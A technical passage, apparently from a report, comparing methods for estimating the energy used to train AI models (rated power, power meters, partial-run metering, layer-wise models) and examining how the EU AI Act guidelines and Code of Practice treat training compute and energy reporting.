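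| Metering the whole run | Access to the machine during training | The meter covers everything that matters |
| Metering a short stretch | A few epochs on the machine, and the length of the full run | The rest of the run resembles the metered part |
| Adding up layers or operations | The architecture, and energy data for the chip | A given layer or operation costs the same in any network |

### Chip-hours times rated power

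The ML CO2 Impact calculator, a web tool, multiplies running time by the chip's rated power. A similar tool, Green Algorithms, has more terms, which del Rey and colleagues set out as

energy = time × (processors + GPUs + memory) × PUE × number of runs

For processors and GPUs, the estimated power draw is the rated power times a usage factor between 0 and 1. Memory counts as about 0.37 watts per gigabyte.

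Running time already reflects slow memory access and waiting, so this method avoids the largest errors of an operation count. What remains is the error in power. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, compared rated power with metered power for nine training runs on machines with eight H100s. The eight chips have a combined rating of 5.6 kW, and the whole machine has a rating of 10.2 kW. For four of the runs, the errors work out as follows:

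| Training run | Metered power per machine (kW) | Error using chip rating | Error using machine rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, one machine | 7.79 | −28% | +31% |
| GPT-3 175B, 64 machines | 7.67 | −27% | +33% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 5.76 | −3% | +77% |
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 4.60 | +22% | +122% |

The headline errors are 27% for the chip rating and 37% for the machine rating. These are close to the errors for the large language models, but simple averages over all nine runs in the paper's table are about 18% and 59%.

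*Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of models derived from open ones, describes chip-hours times rated power as an upper bound, because chips typically draw 60–80% of their rating. That is reasonable for the chips alone, but in eight of Newkirk and colleagues' nine runs the whole machine drew more than the chips' rated power, which leaves out processors, memory and fans. The exception was the ResNet run with small batches, in which the GPUs were busy only 36% of the time.

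Newkirk and colleagues also fitted a formula for the average power of a machine:

power (kW) = 1.86 + β × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

Here 1.86 kW is the idle power, x is the number of operations per machine in one training step, and β is 6.89 for transformers and 6.28 for convolutional networks. Multiplying the predicted power by the running time gave the energy with an average error of 11% for the runs used in the fit and 5% for four others. The fit excluded the ResNet run with small batches, so these errors apply to busy machines.

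The operation count contributes little to this accuracy. With base-10 logarithms, raising x from 10^15 to 10^18 increases the predicted power of a transformer run by only about 3%. The formula mostly replaces the rated 10.2 kW with a realistic figure of about 7 kW. In the paper's example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, this lowers the estimate from 68 to 49 GWh.

### Chip sensors and wall meters

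GPUs and many processors have built-in power sensors. Software such as CodeCarbon reads them at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results. The length of the interval matters for short runs. One run that Newkirk and colleagues analysed lasted about two minutes, so a meter read every five minutes could have missed it.

Sensor readings omit components that have no sensors. *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2024) measured the energy use of the GPU, processor and memory but excluded fans and data connections because they are hard to measure. A wall meter captures all of these, along with losses in the power supply. But it also includes the energy used by any other job on the machine, and it misses the building's cooling and any network equipment with its own power supply.

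Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared estimates from CodeCarbon and the ML CO2 Impact calculator with readings from a plug-in meter, whose display was photographed by a camera. The tests covered 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, run on a workstation with an RTX 4090 GPU. CodeCarbon's figures were consistently 20–30% too low. The calculator's rated-power method gave figures up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones, because it always assumed 300 watts for the GPU, while the workstation drew as much as 534 watts.

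These were inference runs on one machine, but leaving out components should have a similar effect in training. The size of the gap depends on the machine. It was 42–46% on Xu and colleagues' eight-GPU server, so no single correction factor will work for every machine.

A consistent error distorts comparisons less than one that varies between models. If CodeCarbon underestimates the energy used by each of two models on the same workstation by 20% to 30%, the ratio between the estimates is off by at most 14%. Estimates based on rated power can be too high for one model and too low for the other, so their ratio can be off by more than a factor of two.

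### Metering a few epochs

Metering a full run is expensive if the run exists only to be metered. Del Rey and colleagues looked for a cheaper method in a large experiment on image classifiers, whose final version appeared in May 2026. They used three machines:

- a desktop with a GTX 750 Ti, a basic GPU with 2 GB of memory
- a desktop with an RTX 3070 and 8 GB
- a server with an RTX 3090 and 24 GB

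They trained MobileNet V2, NASNet Mobile, ResNet-50, Xception and VGG-16 to tell empty chessboard squares from occupied ones, using 23,807 training images. All five started from pretrained weights. For a sixth network, Inception V3, they trained only the new final layers, to classify everyday objects (the Caltech101 dataset) and dog breeds (Stanford Dogs). They ran each combination 30 times. The basic GPU had enough memory for only the two smallest networks, so the main comparison covers the other two machines.

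#### FLOP and chip usage

On the RTX 3070, energy rose with FLOP, but much less than proportionally. VGG-16 needs 53 times as many FLOP per image as MobileNet V2 but used only about five times as much energy. On the server, however, ResNet-50 used less energy than NASNet Mobile, although it needs nearly seven times as many FLOP. Every network except VGG-16 used more energy per image on the server than on the RTX 3070, probably because the smaller networks left much of the larger GPU idle but still drawing power.

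Larger images also raised energy use substantially, but again less than in proportion to the number of pixels. Enlarging the images for Inception V3 from 75 to 224 pixels a side multiplied the number of pixels by about nine, but energy use rose only about fourfold.

The experiment also tested the usage factor in Green Algorithms, which multiplies a GPU's rated power by its usage. NVIDIA's software reports usage as the share of time during which the GPU is computing anything, so a GPU with one busy core and thousands of idle ones can show 100%. On the desktop's RTX 3070, power climbed steeply once usage passed about 80%, while on the server it rose more evenly. The usage factor therefore overestimated power on the desktop and underestimated it on the server. Del Rey and colleagues consider this worse than using rated power unscaled, which at least tended to overestimate in their tests.

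#### Four methods of estimation

Under fixed settings, epochs took almost exactly the same time, and in at least 90% of runs the power had settled by the tenth epoch. The first two of the authors' methods, called STEP, rely on this stability. The other two, called PRE, need no metering of the run in question:

- STEP-P multiplies the average power over a few settled epochs by the total training time.
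- STEP-E multiplies the energy of a settled epoch by the number of such epochs, then adds the metered energy of the unsettled ones.
- PRE-P predicts average power with a regression and multiplies it by the expected training time. Its inputs include the GPU's specifications, the network's FLOP, the number and size of the images, and the batch size.
- PRE-E uses the same inputs to predict the energy per epoch and multiplies it by the planned number of epochs.

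The authors tested all four on the 30% of runs that they had kept out of the regressions. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which weights large errors heavily:

| Method | Error (kJ) |
|---|---|
| STEP-P | 5.5 |
| STEP-E | 8.0 |
| PRE-P | 30.4 |
| PRE-E | 59.0 |
| Green Algorithms | 159.8 |
| ML CO2 Impact | 185.4 |

Five settled epochs were enough for the STEP methods to work well. Their advantage is unsurprising, since they use measurements from the run whose energy they estimate.

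The PRE results are less certain to carry over to other networks. Each combination was run 30 times, so the held-out runs probably included many repeats of combinations already used to fit the regressions. The authors warn that accuracy may vary on new architectures and hardware. PRE-P also needs a forecast of the training time, which is hard to make for an untested design.

The reference values covered only the GPU and memory, with memory power calculated from the amount in use. This explains why estimates based on rated GPU power were consistently too high here but often too low in Fischer's tests, which measured the whole workstation.

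Del Rey and colleagues suggest STEP-P for models too large to train again, such as BLOOM, which took more than a million GPU-hours. Anyone with the same hardware could measure the average power over a short stretch of training and multiply it by the published running time. That stretch would have to include typical pauses for saving checkpoints, and reinforcement learning would need to be measured separately.

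### Adding up layers or operations

A designer comparing networks that nobody has trained yet has no running times to use. One solution is to measure the energy of common building blocks once, then add up the values for the blocks in each new design.

Getzner, Charpentier and Günnemann (2023), in *Accuracy Is Not the Only Metric That Matters*, estimated the energy used by forward passes on an ordinary processor. They measured the energy use of almost 1,000 random configurations of each main layer type and fitted a separate formula to each type. For convolutional layers, a formula using only the number of multiply-adds predicted the energy use of held-out random layers with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect).

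The formulas did much worse on real networks. R² was 0.31 for the convolutional layers of AlexNet and three VGG networks and 0.35 for the networks as a whole, with mostly overestimates. The metered energies of the individual layers added up to nearly the metered total, so summing layers did not cause the error. The paper suggests that many of its random layers were unlike any that a designer would choose. Including layers from the real networks in the fit raised the overall R² only to 0.45. The random layers also varied enormously in size, which makes a high R² easier to reach and partly explains their near-perfect score.

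Zoubeirou a Mayaki and Charpenay (2025), in *Modeling Energy Consumption in Deep Learning Architectures Using Power Laws*, apply the idea to training on GPUs and to smaller units, such as the separate matrix products within attention. Their method has three steps. It first estimates the efficiency of each operation, meaning the share of the GPU's peak speed that it reaches. For an operation of c FLOP,

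efficiency = η_max × (1 − e^(−k·c^α))

where η_max, k and α come from measurements on the chip. Dividing c by the peak speed times this efficiency gives the duration. The last step multiplies each duration by a fitted weight, in effect the power drawn during that operation, and adds the results to a constant.

For large operations, efficiency levels off at η_max, so time and energy grow in proportion to FLOP, consistent with the fourth premise. For very small operations, efficiency is roughly η_max·k·c^α, so duration grows only as c^(1−α). If α were 0.5, an operation with four times the FLOP would take twice as long.

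The method was tested on transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, using an A100 and an older desktop GPU, the RTX 2080 Ti. In the paper's example, a transformer with 6 layers of width 512 needs an estimated 36 joules per epoch, and one with 12 layers of width 768 needs an estimated 79 joules on the same input, or 2.2 times as much. With standard transformer blocks, the larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters in its layers, so multiplying those parameters by passes would give a ratio of 4.5 instead of 2.2.

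*The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a coarser version of the same correction. It first predicted energy from total computation and memory alone, with an R² of 0.78. Adding a measure of hardware efficiency and details of the architecture raised R² to 0.85 and reduced the typical error by 19%.

The most detailed approach separately estimates the energy used by each kind of activity on the chip. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the sequence of small programs that a GPU runs for a given language model. It calculates how much arithmetic each program does and how much data it moves between levels of memory and between chips, then multiplies each amount by the energy the relevant component uses per unit. Its estimates for A100s were within 3.0–6.8% of measured energy, without any fitting to training or inference runs. They were far more accurate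 than the layer-wise predictor's, but the method requires knowing how the software divides the work among the chips, which published papers often omit.

### Comparing two published models

Suppose a reader wants to know whether Kimi K2 or the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 took more energy to pretrain. The reader has chip-hours for Apertus 1.5 but only the numbers of active parameters and training tokens for Kimi K2.

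For Apertus 1.5, GPU-hours are a better basis for the estimate than parameter counts and passes. *Apertus 1.5* reports 1.5 million GPU-hours of continued pretraining, on top of about 6 million for the original model. At the developers' assumed 560 watts per module, the total of 7.5 million hours comes to about 4.2 GWh, with a plausible range of 3.4 to 5.8 GWh. The low end assumes the modules drew 20% less power, and the high end adds the energy for continued pretraining to the 5 GWh that the developers state for the original run.

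For Kimi K2, the reader has to multiply the operation count, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the active parameters, by an energy per FLOP from metered runs of large models on similar chips. The larger dense OLMo models used 1.7 to 2.8 picojoules per FLOP for the chips alone, which gives 1.4 to 2.3 GWh. But Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts, and the one metered model of that kind, the much smaller OLMoE, used 5.4 picojoules per FLOP, which would give 4.5 GWh. The reader can therefore report about 2 GWh, with a range of 1.4 to 4.5 GWh.

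Apertus 1.5 therefore probably took two to three times as much energy as Kimi K2, but the ranges overlap, so Kimi K2 could have taken more. An operation count partly supports the estimate, since the original Apertus run alone took 2.1 times as many FLOP as Kimi K2.

The Apertus and Kimi K2 figures both leave out cooling, post-training and failed experiments, but the Apertus figure includes the processor built into each module. The Apertus developers also report 9 million GPU-hours, or about 5 GWh, for their whole project. Comparing that total with the Kimi K2 figure would count experiments and other training for Apertus but not for Kimi K2.

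## What European law accepts as an energy estimate

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation on each model, and Annex XI lists what it must contain. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that this includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that if the consumption is unknown, the provider may base the figure on the computational resources used. A provider without a meter reading can therefore start its estimate from an operation count.

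The Bundesnetzagentur also notes that the technical standards meant to set the detailed requirements are still missing. Until they are available, providers have to choose their own way of converting operations into kilowatt-hours. For a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100 GPUs, the chip's rated efficiency gives an estimate of about 2 GWh. The estimate rises to about 12 GWh with the figure reported for Olmo 3 32B, 4.4 picojoules per FLOP, which includes host machines and cooling.

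The public does not normally see these figures. Providers give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Most providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Apertus may well be exempt, but its developers published their energy figures anyway.

### How the Commission counts operations

The European Commission explains how to count training computation in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding on providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They use the count mainly for two thresholds. A model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the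 AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, which brings further duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

Providers can count operations from the architecture by multiplying the number of full passes by the operations in each pass. For some large dense transformers, the guidelines allow the approximation 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is the same formula as the 6ND derived earlier from three matrix products. Using total parameters for Kimi K2, which is not a dense model, would overstate its FLOP 32-fold.

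One of the guidelines' examples is a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 164 epochs on 61 billion tokens. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens, so

6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the guidelines give as 1.5 × 10^23. The model is therefore above the first threshold. Using the size of the dataset without the repeats would have put it far below, at about 10^21.

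The general formula contains an error that matters for reinforcement learning. The text multiplies the operations in a full pass by the number of full passes, but the equation beneath it uses the number of forward passes. The two numbers are equal in ordinary pretraining. In the earlier example, a model with 1 billion parameters generates 100 million tokens and trains on 25 million of them, which takes 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Taken literally, the equation gives 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP because it adds a backward pass to every forward pass used for generation.

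Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin applies only to the number of operations. An energy estimate based on a count within that margin can still have a much larger error, because reported energy per FLOP varied by a factor of three to four among the language models compared earlier.

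#### Counting from chip time

The guidelines' other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Their example is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per GPU and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Anyone who knows the chip-hours can estimate energy more directly by multiplying them by the power per chip. At the 1,355 watts per chip estimated for Olmo 3 32B, including host machine and cooling, 370,000 hours come to about 500 MWh. Multiplying the FLOP by Olmo's 4.4 picojoules gives about 800 MWh. The second figure is higher because the guidelines assume 50% utilisation when converting chip-hours to FLOP, while Olmo's energy per FLOP reflects 31%. If both steps used the same utilisation, the two estimates would match.

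The guidelines describe this term only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation, which could also be mistaken for the usage reading from NVIDIA's software. The formula needs the share of peak speed that the GPUs achieve. The usage reading can be close to 100% during a run that achieves 31% of peak speed, so using it would overstate the FLOP about threefold.

### A count made for capability thresholds

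The Commission wanted a number that indicates how capable a model is likely to be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists four advantages of using training computation for this purpose. It tracks capabilities, developers can estimate it before releasing a model, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with cost. None of these advantages concerns electricity use. The study recommends using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and warns that the link between pretraining computation and capability has weakened as developers rely more on synthetic data and on extra computation when the model runs.

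Work that uses electricity without making the model more capable therefore doesn't need to be in the count. The guidelines exclude several kinds of such work, along with some that does affect capability but is hard to attribute:

| Item | Treatment in the guidelines | Effect on an energy estimate based on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | All operations count equally | Too high or too low, depending on the format |
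| Recomputing activations to save memory | Optional | Too low, by up to a quarter |
| Training teacher models | Optional | Too low if the estimate should cover the teacher |
| Training reward models and value functions | Optional | Too low |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Optional | Too low for development, no effect for the final run |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Optional | Too low |
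| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Optional | Too low |

The error from number formats depends on the source of the energy-per-FLOP value. A value measured on runs with two-byte numbers is probably too high for a run that uses half-byte numbers and too low for one that uses four-byte numbers. The underestimate can be large, since Iyengar and colleagues found a sevenfold difference in their tests of image generators.

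The error from recomputation can cancel out. A run that recomputes all activations takes about eight FLOP per parameter per token, but its developers may count only six. If the energy per FLOP comes from a similar run whose developers also recomputed everything and counted six, that figure already includes the energy used for recomputation.

The exclusions can remove most of the computation from the count when a teacher model writes the training text. Suppose a teacher with 10 billion parameters writes all the text for a student with 1 billion, and the teacher was trained on the same number of tokens as the student. For each token, training the student takes 6 billion FLOP, writing the text took 20 billion and training the teacher took 60 billion. If the text is private, the student's cumulative count has to include writing it, as well as any text the provider later discarded, but not training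 the teacher. The count then covers 26 billion of the 86 billion FLOP. If the provider publishes the text, the count can drop to 6 billion, although the electricity use is the same.

Leaving out the teacher's training is defensible for energy too, because the training of a teacher with several students would otherwise be counted in full for each one. Leaving out a reward model that a provider trained for one run is harder to defend. A value function, which predicts how well an unfinished answer will score, can be as large as the model itself. If it also trains on the same tokens, it doubles the FLOP for updates.

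Experiments make the largest difference for some developers. They took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding synthetic data, so a count of only the final runs would cover less than a fifth of the chip time. Leaving them out is an error if "the energy consumption of the model" includes experiments. The guidelines don't settle this, because their exclusions apply to the thresholds and not to Annex XI. But a provider that has already made the count for the thresholds has an obvious reason to reuse it for energy.

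### The mistake in footnote 13

According to footnote 13 of the guidelines, a dense transformer is large enough for 6PD if it has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. The computation that depends on context length is then supposed to be negligible.

Nearly every language model passes this test, which compares the number of parameters with one twelfth of the context length. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,900, and a model with 7 billion parameters has more than 600,000 times that many. The guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues, whose condition is that the model's width should exceed one twelfth of the context length. The footnote apparently replaces width with the number of parameters.

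The formula 6PD can undercount the FLOP needed to train on long contexts. A dense model of width 4,096 fails Kaplan and colleagues' condition at 131,072 tokens. At that length, attention takes 2.7 times as many FLOP as the parameters do, so a run entirely on such sequences would take 3.7 times 6PD. A provider could report 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. An energy estimate based on the reported count would be too low by the same factor, other things being equal.

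Kaplan and colleagues' condition is too loose, so correcting the footnote to refer to width would not be enough. Even if the estimate has no other error, it stays within the guidelines' 30% margin only when the context length is at most 3.6 times the width, or about 14,700 tokens for a width of 4,096.

The mistake probably affects few pretraining runs today, because developers tend to use long sequences for only a small part of training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. The 30% margin still applies, so a provider that knows its attention term is large should not rely on the footnote.

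### The Code of Practice and the Ombudsman

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) reproduces the commitments. Signatories document at least the information listed in a standard form, update it when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The Code encourages them to consider publishing some of this information but does not require them to publish any.

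Providers use the form to report energy consumption during training and, where applicable, inference, according to the Green Software Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes less energy-intensive software. The form includes an exemption for providers that lack critical information from their computing or hardware supplier.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected that the Act contains no such exemption. He complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, arguing that the exemption violates the text of the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

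The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had suggested.

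Anjinho has since closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 8 October 2026).

The exemption is hard to justify for training on technical grounds. A provider that rents chips may not know their power draw or the data centre's PUE, but it almost always knows what kind of chip it rented and for how many hours. In the tests by Newkirk and colleagues, rated power was typically within about 40% of metered power for large language models. The PUE values of the sites discussed earlier ranged from 1.04 to 1.5. A provider can therefore make a rough estimate from public figures, and Annex XI allows this.

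### Should the law accept estimates?

A stricter rule would require metered energy. Irina Orssich, who heads a team for AI policy at the Commission, told Euronews (2024) that energy came up in the negotiations on the Act but "it was hardly possible to measure it". The negotiators found no way to put it into legally measurable terms. Estimates also suit models whose developers did not meter the training, since repeating it just to meter it would waste a lot of electricity.

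Outsiders can check an estimate if the provider states the inputs. Erben and colleagues point out that third parties such as cloud companies could verify how much computation a provider used without seeing proprietary information. A metered total can be harder to interpret if the provider doesn't say what the meter covered, as with the inconsistent figures for OLMo 2 13B and Apertus.

*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) argues that negotiators weakened the environmental provisions that the European Parliament had wanted in June 2023, particularly those on the energy used for inference and on risk assessments. Lagodinsky objects more narrowly to providers that report no figure at all, an objection that does not depend on rejecting estimates.

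The stronger objection to estimates is that they are hard to compare. The rule lets one provider report only chip electricity at rated efficiency while another includes host machines, cooling and failed experiments, so a lower figure may only mean that the provider counted less. The 30% margin for FLOP does not address these differences.

The Commission is working on a common method. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported a consultation, open until 15 May, for a study meant to inform the Act's energy objectives and the design of a possible AI energy label. Its questions covered development and training as well as use, including how easily companies can obtain the necessary data and which measures of AI performance are suitable. According to Digital Watch, the Commission considers data on computational resources, electricity consumption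 and hardware necessary for a full picture, and the AI Office will publish a summary of the responses.

A label would need a stricter method than Annex XI requires, because buyers would use it to compare models. If providers could still report either 2 GWh or 12 GWh for the same 10^25 FLOP, the label could rank models by their providers' accounting instead of by electricity use.
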